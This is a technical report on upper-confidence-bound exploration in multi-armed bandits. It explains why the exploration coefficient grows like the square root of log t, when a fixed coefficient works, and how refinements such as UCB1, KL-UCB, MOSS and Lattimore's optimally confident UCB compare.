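# Upper-confidence-bound exploration: why the bonus grows with the logarithm of time, and when a fixed bonus works

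## The bandit problem and the upper-confidence-bound rule

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules are methods for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown in advance. At each round, a UCB rule scores every option by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its estimated value, then takes the option with the highest score. The bonus is a coefficient multiplied by the standard error of the estimate. In most of the theory, the coefficient grows slowly, like the square root of log t at round t, while in many short experiments it is fixed at about 2. The reasons for both choices are easiest to see in the simplest problem to which the rule applies.

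### Arms, gaps and regret

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces K slot machines, or "arms", for T rounds. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees only the random reward from that arm. The name is an old joke about slot machines, which Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, describe as being "as effective as human bandits in separating the victim from his money". They considered clinical trials a worthier setting, where the arms are treatments and the patients arrive one after another.

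Write $\mu_a$ for the mean reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ for the mean of the best arm. The gap of an arm is $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$. Regret is the reward that the player loses over the run by not always pulling the best arm, and its expected value splits up neatly:

$$\text{expected regret} = \sum_a \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the player pulled arm $a$ in T rounds. If the arms have means 0.9 and 0.6 and the player pulls the worse one 50 times on average, expected regret is 15, whether the run lasted a hundred rounds or a million. So everything comes down to how often a player pulls bad arms.

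A player who tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average can get stuck on the worse arm (a "lock-in"). Suppose the two arms above each give a reward of 1 or 0. With probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the better arm gives 0 on its first pull and the worse arm gives 1. The worse arm's average then always stays above 0, so the player never pulls the better arm again, and its average stays at 0. These runs lose 0.3 per round on average, so over 10,000 rounds they add about 0.06 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 180 to the expected regret.

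Exploring at random fixes this, but it keeps spending pulls on bad arms. The ε-greedy rule pulls a random arm with probability ε and the arm with the best average otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, the worse arm gets at least 5% of the pulls no matter how strong the evidence against it, which adds about 150 to the regret over the same 10,000 rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, note that any constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to time, and they fix this by shrinking ε like 1/t. In their experiments the modified rule did best on almost every problem, but only after they had searched for a good setting on each one and supplied the true gap between the two best arms. With worse settings, its performance degraded quickly. It also explores all arms equally, so it wastes pulls when there are many bad arms and some are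 much worse than others.

### Estimate plus coefficient times width

A UCB rule explores where the player is still ignorant. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single reward. After N pulls the average of an arm's rewards has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which is the arm's width. Four times as many pulls halve it. Once every arm has had one pull, the player chooses in round t

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[\hat\mu_a + \beta_t \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N_a}}\right],$$

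where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward of arm $a$ so far, $N_a$ is its number of pulls so far, and $\beta_t$ is the exploration coefficient. The product $\beta_t\sigma/\sqrt{N_a}$ is the bonus.

The coefficient sets how many standard deviations of the estimated mean are added to an arm's estimate. For Gaussian rewards and a number of pulls fixed in advance, the true mean exceeds the estimate by more than two standard deviations about 2.3% of the time, and by more than three about 0.13% of the time. A constant coefficient can cause problems in a bandit run because the number of pulls isn't fixed in advance and the bound can fail at every round.

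*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea behind the rule the optimism principle and traces it to Lai and Robbins. An arm can have the highest score because its average is high or because the player has rarely tried it, so its width is large. Pulling it is useful in both cases. If the arm is good, the player collects a good reward. Otherwise, the pull narrows its width, and its score tends to drop towards its mediocre true mean.

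When the best arm's confidence bound is valid, its score is at least its true mean $\mu^*$. A worse arm can then win a round only if its own score is at least $\mu^*$, so its bonus plus any overestimate in its average must cover the gap between its true mean and $\mu^*$. Each further pull shrinks the bonus and tends to reduce the overestimate, so the arm can't keep winning for long. If the best arm's bound falls below $\mu^*$, this argument no longer guarantees that the player will return to the best arm.

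### Three rounds by hand

Suppose two arms, A and B, both have σ = 1. At the start of round 10, A has had eight pulls and averages 3.0, while B has had one pull, which paid 1.5. For simplicity, suppose also that every further pull of A pays exactly 3.0, so its average stays the same. One player keeps the coefficient at 2. Another uses $\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln t}$, which first exceeds 2 at round 8, so the two players start round 10 with similar coefficients.

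| Round | A's pulls so far | Score of A, constant 2 | Score of B, constant 2 | $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ | Score of A, growing | Score of B, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3.0 + 0.71 = 3.71 | 1.5 + 2.00 = 3.50 | 2.15 | 3.0 + 0.76 = 3.76 | 1.5 + 2.15 = 3.65 |
| 11 | 9 | 3.0 + 0.67 = 3.67 | 1.5 + 2.00 = 3.50 | 2.19 | 3.0 + 0.73 = 3.73 | 1.5 + 2.19 = 3.69 |
| 12 | 10 | 3.0 + 0.63 = 3.63 | 1.5 + 2.00 = 3.50 | 2.23 | 3.0 + 0.70 = 3.70 | 1.5 + 2.23 = 3.73 |

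Both players pull A in rounds 10 and 11. In round 12 the player with the constant pulls A again, and the player with the growing coefficient switches to B. B's bonus stayed at 2.00 under the constant, but under the growing coefficient it rose from 2.15 to 2.23 only because time had passed. A's bonus fell in both cases, since an extra pull narrows the width faster than the logarithm raises the coefficient. George Washington University's course page *Upper Confidence Boundary (UCB)* explains that the logarithm grows ever more slowly but without limit, so every arm eventually gets another pull.

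Whether B is pulled again in round 13 depends on the reward. If the reward is 1.1, B's average drops to 1.3, its width to 0.71, and its score to 2.90, well below A's 3.72. If the reward is 4.5, B's average becomes 3.0 and its score 4.60, so B is pulled again.

The player with the constant coefficient returns to B in round 19. By then A has had 17 pulls, and its shrinking bonus has brought its score below B's 3.50. If B's only pull had paid 0.9 instead, B's score under the constant coefficient would stay at 2.9, below A's average of 3.0, and this player would never pull B again. The player with the growing coefficient would return to B in round 30.

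### What a fixed bonus is

The common shorthand "fixed bonus" is slightly misleading, because only the coefficient is fixed. The bonus still shrinks each time an arm is pulled, as A's did under the constant 2. If the bonus were the same number for every arm in every round, it would cancel out of the comparison, and the player would just pull the arm with the highest average.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) compares a new exploration method with a UCB baseline over 200 rounds and four arms. The baseline's coefficient is fixed at 2, which the paper calls canonical. The width of its bonus is the square root of a predictive variance, because an arm's value can drift in these problems. The paper also tries coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3. The best value is 0.5 where reward noise dominates and 1 elsewhere.

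Some constants, like that 2, come from convention, while others come from a formula that contains the run length T. An anytime rule has a coefficient that depends on the current round t, and the player may stop at any time. A horizon rule needs T before the run begins. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives the bonus for such a rule as $\sqrt{2\ln T/N}$, with T where an anytime rule would have t. The rule's coefficient stays the same throughout the run, so the bonus counts as fixed, even though a longer run would call for a larger coefficient. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse this case under the name "constant level of exploration", with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ for Gaussian rewards. Strictly, their T leaves out the first pull of each arm. The coefficient is 3.3 for a run of 200 rounds and 4.3 for one of 10,000.

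A coefficient may change during a run, and it may separately be larger for longer runs. The usual coefficient of 2 stays constant during a run and is the same for runs of any length.

### Converting other notations

Papers rarely write the bonus as a coefficient times a width. Many fold σ into the constant, and some put the coefficient under the square root. Gaussian-process papers often write $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ for the coefficient called $\beta_t$ here, so a β of 4 in those papers corresponds to a β of 2 in this report.

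The most common bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln t/N}$, from the UCB1 rule that Auer and colleagues analysed for rewards between 0 and 1. A reward in [0, 1] has variance at most 1/4, so σ is at most 1/2 and the worst-case width is $1/(2\sqrt{N})$. Dividing the bonus by that width gives $\beta_t = 2\sqrt{2\ln t} = \sqrt{8\ln t}$. The same division turns $\sqrt{\rho\ln t/N}$ into $2\sqrt{\rho\ln t}$. Lecture notes from McGill University use $c\sqrt{\ln t/N}$ and describe c only as controlling the degree of exploration. The last column of the table gives each coefficient at round 200, or for a horizon of 200.

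| Bonus as written | Assumed σ | Coefficient in widths | Type | Value at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{2\ln t/N}$, UCB1 (Auer and colleagues) | 1/2 | $\sqrt{8\ln t}$ | anytime | 6.5 |
| $\sqrt{\rho\ln t/N}$ | 1/2 | $2\sqrt{\rho\ln t}$ | anytime | 4.6 for ρ = 1 |
| $c\sqrt{\ln t/N}$ (McGill University) | 1/2 | $2c\sqrt{\ln t}$ | anytime | 4.6 for c = 1 |
| $\sqrt{2\ln T/N}$ (*Bandit theory part I*) | 1/2 | $\sqrt{8\ln T}$ | horizon | 6.5 |
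| $\sqrt{2\ln(T^2/\delta)/N}$ (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | $\sqrt{2\ln(T^2/\delta)}$ | horizon | 5.2 for δ = 0.05 |
| $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln T}/\sqrt{N}$ (Ren and Zhang) | any | $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ | horizon | 3.3 |

The δ in the fifth row is a confidence parameter that the player picks: the smaller it is, the less often any bound fails.

The conversion matters because the same coefficient can mean very different amounts of exploration. A coefficient of 2 can mean two widths, but c = 2 in the third row means 9.2 worst-case widths by round 200. An arm's true width can also be much smaller than the worst case. For example, an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.9 has σ = 0.3, so UCB1's bonus at round 200 is nearly 11 of its true widths.

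Auer and colleagues evidently found this too generous in practice. They also tested a variant, UCB1-Tuned, whose bonus is $\sqrt{(\ln t/N)\cdot\min(1/4, V)}$, where V is a deliberately high estimate of the arm's variance. It beat UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. V includes a safety margin of $\sqrt{2\ln t/N}$, which at round 200 stays above 1/4 until an arm has had about 170 pulls, so the cap of 1/4 nearly always applies in a run that short. The bonus is then $\sqrt{\ln t}$ worst-case widths, a coefficient that reaches 2 at round 55 and 2.3 at round 200. Over the last three-quarters of a 200-round run, UCB1-Tuned is therefore hard to tell apart from a rule with a fixed coefficient of 2.

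### Where the rule came from

Ren and Zhang trace the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials and credit Herbert Robbins with formally introducing it in 1952. In Robbins's solution for two arms, the player writes down in advance two sparse lists of rounds, one for each arm. The player pulls the listed arm in those rounds and the arm with the higher average in all others. Average regret per round goes to zero, but the method is crude because the lists don't depend on the data.

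Lai and Robbins replaced the lists with confidence bounds in 1985. They showed that, under mild conditions, the regret of any rule that does reasonably well on every problem must grow at least like log T, and they built a rule that attains this limit. Their rule differs slightly from the modern one. In each round, the player identifies a leader, which is the arm with the highest average among those that have had at least a set fraction of all pulls. The player also considers one other candidate, taking the arms in turn, and pulls it if its upper confidence bound is no lower than the leader's average. Otherwise the player pulls the leader. For Gaussian rewards, the coefficient in their bound is close to $\sqrt{2\ln t}$. They let it grow for the same reason people give today, which is that the player should be surer that the leader is not an inferior arm as more rounds go by.

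Two years later, *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Lai, 1987) introduced a rule for a known horizon $T$ that scores every arm and pulls the one with the highest score. In the Gaussian case, the coefficient for an arm pulled $N$ times is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln(T/N)}$, which falls as $N$ grows. In Lai's simulations, the rule also did very well at moderate horizons. *Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret* (Agrawal, 1995) removed the need for a known horizon and used scores that depend on an arm's rewards only through their average, which made them much easier to compute.

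UCB1 is a simple variant of Agrawal's rule. Auer and colleagues showed that, for any reward distributions on [0, 1], its regret stays below a logarithmic bound after any number of plays. Earlier guarantees held only in the limit. The bonus in their formula, $\sqrt{2\ln t/N}$, is just large enough for a standard tail inequality to show that each bound fails with probability at most $t^{-4}$.

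## Why the coefficient grows like the square root of log t

### From failure probability to coefficient

An arm's confidence bound fails when its sample average lies more than β widths below its true mean. For Gaussian rewards and a number of pulls fixed in advance, this happens with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. Auer and colleagues used the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which gives the same expression for any rewards between 0 and 1 when the width is set to its worst-case value. At β = 2 the expression gives 13.5%, while the exact Gaussian probability is 2.3%.

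A player who wants a failure probability of at most δ therefore needs

$$\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The logarithm comes from the Gaussian tails, which thin out so fast that cutting the risk δ a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, raises the coefficient only from 3.03 to 4.29. We still have to choose how small δ should be.

Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback–Leibler Upper Confidence Bounds for Optimal Sequential Allocation*, give a simple reason for setting the failure probability δ to 1/T. At worst, a failed bound keeps the player on an inferior arm for the whole run, which adds ΔT to the regret. If this happens with probability 1/T, it adds at most Δ to the expected regret, however long the run is. If it happens with a constant probability of 1%, it adds 0.01ΔT, which grows in proportion to T. Putting δ = 1/T into the formula gives $\sqrt{2\ln T}$. A player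 who doesn't know T can use the current round t instead, which gives $\sqrt{2\ln t}$.

Adding up the failure probabilities over a run gives much the same answer. The table shows this sum for one arm, using $e^{-\beta^2/2}$ for each round.

| Failure probability at round t | Coefficient | Total over 10,000 rounds | Total over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 2 | 1,353 | 135,335 |
| $1/t$ | $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ | 9.8 | 14.4 |
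| $1/t^2$ | $\sqrt{4\ln t}$ | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| $1/t^4$ | $\sqrt{8\ln t}$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a constant coefficient, the sum of the per-step failure probabilities grows in proportion to T. If the failure probability at step t is $1/t$, the sum grows like $\ln T$, and if it is any higher power of $1/t$, the sum stays bounded. Changing the power only changes the constant multiplying $\ln t$ under the square root, so the coefficient is always a multiple of $\sqrt{\ln t}$.

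The number of pulls isn't fixed in advance. A player tends to stop pulling an arm just after it has had bad luck, so the rewards affect when its average stops changing. To be safe, we can require the bound to hold for every possible number of pulls from 1 to t. Adding up the t small failure probabilities can give a total t times as large as a single one, and the proofs below differ mainly in how much they enlarge the bonus to compensate.

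### The UCB1 theorem

With K arms and T rounds, the logarithmic bound that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1's expected regret is

$$8\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a.$$

Regret is the sum of each arm's gap times the number of times it is pulled, so it is enough to bound the expected number of pulls of any given inferior arm $a$.

Suppose the player pulls arm $a$ at round t. Its score must then have been at least as high as the best arm's. Write $c$ for an arm's bonus, $\sqrt{2\ln t/N}$. At least one of these must be true:

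- **Underestimate:** the best arm's average is at least its bonus $c$ below its true mean.
- **Overestimate:** arm $a$'s average is at least its bonus $c$ above its true mean.
- **Too few pulls:** twice arm $a$'s bonus is more than the gap $\Delta_a$.

If none of them held, the best arm's score would be above $\mu^*$. Arm $a$'s average would be less than one bonus above $\mu_a$, so its score would be less than $\mu_a$ plus two bonuses, and that sum is at most $\mu^*$. The best arm would then have the higher score, so the algorithm would not have played arm $a$.

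The "too few pulls" condition is the only one that has nothing to do with luck. Twice the bonus exceeds the gap only while

$$N < \frac{8\ln t}{\Delta_a^2},$$

so once arm $a$ has had $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ pulls, the condition can't hold again during the run. Every later pull of arm $a$ needs an underestimate or an overestimate.

For a given number of pulls, each of those two failures has probability at most $e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4}$. The proof then allows for every possible pair of pull counts for the best arm and arm $a$. There are at most $t^2$ pairs, each with a failure probability of at most $2t^{-4}$, so the total for round $t$ is at most $2/t^2$. The sum over all rounds is at most $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3. The proof uses a fourth power because summing over the pairs multiplies the bound by $t^2$, and the sum over rounds is finite only if the bound still falls faster than $1/t$.

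Rounding the number of pulls up to a whole number adds at most 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_a^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Multiplying by $\Delta_a$ and adding over the arms gives the theorem.

For two arms with means 0.9 and 0.6, UCB1's bound on pulls of the worse arm is 823 in 10,000 rounds, which gives a regret of at most 247. The greedy player's regret from lock-ins is about 180 over the same run. Over a million rounds, the UCB1 bound on regret rises only to 370, while the greedy player's regret from lock-ins rises to 18,000. The UCB1 bound is uninformative until about round 570, because before then it allows more pulls of the worse arm than there are rounds.

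The constant 8 is also much larger than it needs to be. The proof allows arm $a$'s overestimate to cover half the gap and its bonus to cover the other half. After many pulls, though, the overestimate is usually small, so the algorithm typically stops choosing the arm once its bonus alone is below the gap. That takes $2\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ pulls, a quarter of the bound. Another factor of 4 comes from the size of the bonus, because $\sqrt{8\ln t}$ widths is twice $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ and the number of pulls grows with the square of the coefficient.

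Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, show how far the coefficient can come down. In the notation used here, they study $\beta_t = \sqrt{2\alpha\ln t}$, where UCB1 has α = 4. Their proof treats the best arm and the inferior arm separately, so it pays a factor of t for the unknown number of pulls, where the UCB1 proof pays $t^2$. It works for any α above 2. They then point to a "peeling" argument, which divides the possible numbers of pulls into blocks that grow geometrically. The average changes little within a block and there are only about ln t blocks, so the price is a factor of roughly ln t, and any α above 1 is enough. At α = 1 the coefficient is $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, the same value that a failure probability of $1/t$ gave. (In the bonus $\sqrt{\rho\ln t/N}$, this is ρ = 1/2, and smaller values lose the guarantee.)

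All these results concern regret averaged over many runs. A growing coefficient keeps that average low, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that a single run of UCB can still have regret of order T, with a probability that shrinks only like an inverse power of T. Anytime rules, which don't know T in advance, basically can't do better, whereas a rule that knows T can make large regrets much rarer.

The schedule also depends on the tails of the reward distribution. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's general recipe, the bonus always depends on ln t/N, but it takes the square root only when the tail bound is Gaussian in shape. If the rewards have heavy tails but finite variance, the player can still get logarithmic regret by replacing the average with an estimate that outliers affect less. For still heavier tails, where the variance may be infinite, *Bandit theory part I* gives a regret that depends more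 steeply on the gap.

### How slowly it grows

| Round t | $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ | $\sqrt{8\ln t}$ (UCB1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 4.29 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 6.07 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 7.43 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 8.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 10.51 |

The coefficient doubles when the round number is raised to the fourth power. It goes from 2.15 at round 10 to 4.29 at round 10,000, and would reach 8.58 only at round $10^{16}$. The number of times the player pulls an inferior arm is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so that arm gets only twice as many pulls in a million rounds as in a thousand.

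The coefficient grows so slowly that the growth is hard to see in a short experiment. A constant coefficient of 3 stays within 20% of $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ from about round 23 to about round 1,100. Over that range, changing the number in front of $\ln t$ from 2 to 8 affects the coefficient more than the growth does.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

The upper bounds show that a coefficient of order $\sqrt{\ln t}$ is enough. The Lai–Robbins bound shows that much less is not enough for any rule whose regret, on every problem in the family, grows more slowly than every power of T. For such a rule,

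$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\text{expected regret}}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{KL}(a,*)},$$

where KL(a, *) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm $a$ and those of the best arm. It measures how much evidence one reward from arm $a$ gives, on average, that it didn't come from the best arm. For Gaussian rewards the divergence is $\Delta_a^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the player must pull arm $a$ at least about $2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ times in a long run.

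The result would be false without the condition on every problem. *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* gives the example of a player who always pulls arm 1. This player has zero regret on every problem where arm 1 is best, which falls below any positive lower bound, but has regret proportional to T on all the others.

The proof compares two problems. Take a Gaussian problem in which arm B is worse than the best arm by Δ. Now make a copy in which B's mean is raised until it is just above the best arm's, and change nothing else. The player can only tell the two problems apart by pulling B. After N pulls in the copy, B's average would have to be about Δ too low to look as it does in the original, and this has probability of roughly

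$$e^{-N\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Suppose that in the original problem the player usually pulls B only $(1-\varepsilon)\,2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. The player is then fooled in the copy with probability about $T^{-(1-\varepsilon)}$. A fooled player rarely pulls B, which is the best arm in the copy, and so loses an amount proportional to T. The expected regret in the copy is therefore at least of order $T^{\varepsilon}$, but the condition rules out regret that grows as a power of T.

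Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the full proof for rewards of 0 or 1. They reweight each outcome by its likelihood ratio to convert probabilities in one problem into probabilities in the other. They then use a version of the law of large numbers to show that the evidence can't exceed its average by much.

With coefficient β, a player stops pulling B roughly when $\beta\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ falls below Δ, after about $\beta^2\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ pulls. To reach the Lai–Robbins number of $2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta^2$, β must be about $\sqrt{2\ln T}$, the same coefficient that the tail calculation gives. With a constant coefficient, the number of pulls stays at about $\beta^2\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ however long the run is, so the player must violate the condition on some problem.

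The Lai–Robbins bound holds only in the limit, and a finite run can need less exploration. *Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies* (Lattimore, 2018) gives a finite version for Gaussian rewards with σ = 1. If a rule's worst regret on any problem over T rounds is R, then its regret on a given problem is at least roughly $\sum_a 2\ln(T/R)/\Delta_a$, minus terms that depend on the gaps. For a rule with worst-case regret near $\sqrt{KT}$, this is about half the Lai–Robbins amount when T is large. It is still logarithmic in T, but the amount of exploration needed depends on how much regret the player will accept on the worst problem.

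### KL-UCB and the leading constant

For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case width only fits arms with means near one half. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, analysed a rule that builds the bound from the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. An arm's score is the largest value $q$ for which

$$N\cdot\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu, q) \le f(t),$$

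where kl is the divergence between two coin flips with means $\hat\mu$ and $q$, and $f(t)$ is about ln t. The score is thus the highest mean that the arm's data haven't yet made too implausible.

At round 200, an arm that has averaged 0.9 over 50 pulls has a UCB1 score of 1.36. With $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ widths its score is 1.13, still above 1, the largest possible mean. Its KL-UCB score with $f(t) = \ln t$ is 0.985. For an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 50 pulls, the scores are closer, at 0.80 for KL-UCB and 0.83 for $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ widths.

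For Gaussian rewards, the condition reduces to the usual rule with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2f(t)}$, so KL-UCB keeps the same schedule but changes the shape of the bound to fit the rewards. Garivier and Cappé proved that its regret guarantee is better than UCB's for all bounded rewards and that it reaches the Lai–Robbins limit when rewards are 0 or 1.

Cappé and colleagues set $f(t) = \ln t + 3\ln\ln t$ in their main theorem. The second term accounts for the unknown number of pulls. By their tail bound, the best arm's score is too low at round $t$ with probability at most about $e\,(\ln t)^2 e^{-f(t)}$. With $f(t) = \ln t$ alone, these bounds would sum to order $(\ln T)^3$, more than the logarithmic regret they want to prove. Adding $3\ln\ln t$ divides each bound by $(\ln t)^3$, which reduces the sum to about $e\ln\ln T$. In practice they recommend $f(t) = \ln t$, which gave slightly lower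 regret in their simulations.

The table shows how each refinement changes the guarantee for arms with means 0.9 and 0.6 over 10,000 rounds. The leading term is the part of the proved bound that grows like ln T, and the last column adds the remaining terms.

| Rule and proof | Leading term for pulls of the worse arm | Value | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 (Auer and colleagues) | $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ | 819 | 823 |
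| UCB with $f(t) = \ln t + 3\ln\ln t$ (Cappé and colleagues) | $\ln T/(2\Delta^2)$ | 51 | 364 |
| KL-UCB with the same $f(t)$ (Cappé and colleagues) | $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(0.6, 0.9)$ | 30 | 250 |

The leading term falls by a factor of 28, and 30 is the Lai–Robbins number. But the full guarantee only falls by a factor of about 3, because the remaining terms are still much larger than the leading one after 10,000 rounds. Comparing leading constants is useful for very long runs. For shorter runs, the simulations of Garivier and Cappé are better evidence. KL-UCB was the only method in them that always beat basic UCB, and it also did well at short horizons.

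Auer and colleagues came close to the best constant in their 2002 paper with a second rule, UCB2, which plays an arm for a block of rounds each time it is chosen. The leading constant in its bound can be made as close to $1/(2\Delta^2)$ as the player likes, but other terms in the bound grow without limit as it gets closer. In their tests, UCB2 always did slightly worse than UCB1-Tuned.

### Bonuses that stop growing

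Choosing δ = 1/T guards against every mistake as if it would lose the player the whole run's reward. But confusing two arms with a small gap between their mean rewards loses little per round. *Regret Analysis of the Anytime Optimally Confident UCB Algorithm* (Lattimore, 2016) uses this to derive a better failure probability.

Take σ = 1 and ignore logarithms. Telling an arm with gap Δ apart from the best takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls and so costs about $1/\Delta$ in regret. Wrongly giving up on an arm that is better by Δ costs about ΔT. Setting the expected cost of the mistake, δΔT, equal to $1/\Delta$ gives

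$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{T\Delta^2}.$$

The player doesn't know Δ, but an arm has had about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls by the time there is enough data to decide whether to drop it. N can therefore replace $1/\Delta^2$, and δ becomes N/T. The coefficient is then $\sqrt{2\ln(T/N)}$, which doesn't depend on t and is the same as in Lai's 1987 rule for Gaussian rewards.

Ren and Zhang proved a finite-time bound for this rule with Gaussian rewards. The number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most

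$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\left(2L + 1 + \epsilon\right),$$

where L is roughly $\ln x - \ln\ln x$ with $x = T\Delta^2/\sigma^2$. The remainder ε never exceeds 14.8 and goes to zero as x grows. For σ = 1, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the main part is 49 pulls, against 74 for $2\ln T/\Delta^2$. The remainder could add up to 59 more at this length, so the saving in the bound only becomes certain in longer runs.

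Ren and Zhang also found a log log correction for a coefficient held constant throughout a run of known length. With the best coefficient, the bound on regret grows like $2\ln T - 3\ln\ln T$, instead of the $2\ln T$ given by the standard choice of $\sqrt{2\ln T}$. The regret bound is smaller because the true Gaussian tail is thinner than $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, and because a confidence bound that fails usually does so by a small margin, which adds little regret. At T = 10,000, their formula puts the best coefficient at about 3.4, compared with 4.3 for $\sqrt{2\ln T}$. Lai's 1987 conditions nearly allowed this correction, since they let the exploration term fall below ln T by any multiple of ln ln T smaller than 3/2.

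The guarantee $\sum_a \ln T/\Delta_a$ grows without limit as the gaps shrink towards zero, even though playing an almost equal arm adds little regret. If every inferior arm has gap $\Delta$, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta T$, and the guarantee is of order $K\ln T/\Delta$. The worst gap is the one where these two are about equal, which gives UCB a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. No rule can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{KT}$, so UCB's bound is too high by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$. *Optimally Confident UCB* (Lattimore, 2015) states that UCB does have regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ on some problems, so the extra factor isn't just a weakness in the proofs.

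Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, removed the extra factor with a rule called MOSS (Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case). Its bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{0,\ln(T/(KN))\}}{N}}.$$

The K comes from the same balance as before. With K arms at a similar gap, the unavoidable regret is about K/Δ, so the player can accept a failure probability K times larger. Each arm's coefficient falls as the arm is pulled and reaches zero once the arm has had its equal share, T/K, of the pulls. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the coefficient is 5.3 widths after one pull, 3.0 after 100 pulls and zero after 1,000.

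*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives worst-case guarantees of $10\sqrt{(K-1)T\ln T}$ for UCB1 and $49\sqrt{KT}$ for MOSS. The MOSS guarantee is smaller only after about 27 billion rounds, even with many arms. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) gives a somewhat better bound for MOSS, $39\sqrt{KT}$ plus the sum of the gaps. Constants like these are loose, so the bounds don't show which rule performs better, but the proved advantage of MOSS applies only to extremely long runs.

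MOSS can also do much worse than UCB. Lattimore's 2018 paper gives an example with K arms, where one arm is 1/K worse than the best and all the others are worse by 1. Over $K^3$ rounds, UCB's regret is of order $K\ln K$ and MOSS's is of order $K^2$. Only the top two arms are hard to tell apart, and separating them takes about $K^2$ pulls of each. But after $K^2$ pulls of an arm, T/(KN) is about 1 and the bonus has vanished, so the player may settle on the wrong arm. In simulations, the failure became extreme only at about 1,000 arms.

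**Optimally confident UCB.** Lattimore's 2015 rule was the first to combine a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ with regret of the right order on each separate problem. Its bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{N}\ln\frac{\psi T}{t}},$$

where α must be above 2 and ψ at least 2. Lattimore found that α = 3 worked consistently well. The coefficient falls as the run goes on, which is the opposite of the usual schedule. The number of rounds t is also the total number of pulls of all the arms, so T/t resembles the T/(KN) in MOSS, with the actual total in place of K times one arm's pulls. The falling coefficient made the proof harder, because Lattimore had to show that the best arm gets enough pulls before its bonus becomes too small.

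The same paper refutes a conjecture by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi about the lowest regret any rule could achieve. If the conjecture were true, adding a single arm barely worse than the best would greatly reduce the pulls needed to rule out each of the other arms.

The rule needs T in advance, but the anytime version in Lattimore's 2016 paper doesn't, and its worst-case regret is within a factor of $\sqrt{\ln\ln T}$ of the best possible. The 2018 paper introduced Ada-UCB, which replaces the K in MOSS with an estimate of how many arms are still competitive, based on how often the player has pulled each one. In the example where MOSS fails, this estimate is about 2. Ada-UCB achieves the Lai–Robbins constant and worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, and its regret is always at most a constant times the standard UCB guarantee.

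The next table shows one neglected arm under each rule, in a game with ten arms and 10,000 rounds. The player pulls each arm ten times in the first 100 rounds, then keeps pulling every arm except the neglected one.

| Rule | Coefficient in widths | Round 100 | Round 10,000 | Gain over UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | $\sqrt{8\ln t}$ | 6.1 | 8.6 | |
| KL-UCB, Gaussian, $f(t)=\ln t$ | $\sqrt{2\ln t}$ | 3.0 | 4.3 | best leading constant |
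| Lai's 1987 rule | $\sqrt{2\ln(T/N)}$ | 3.7 | 3.7 | best leading constant, and a logarithm that shrinks with the gap |
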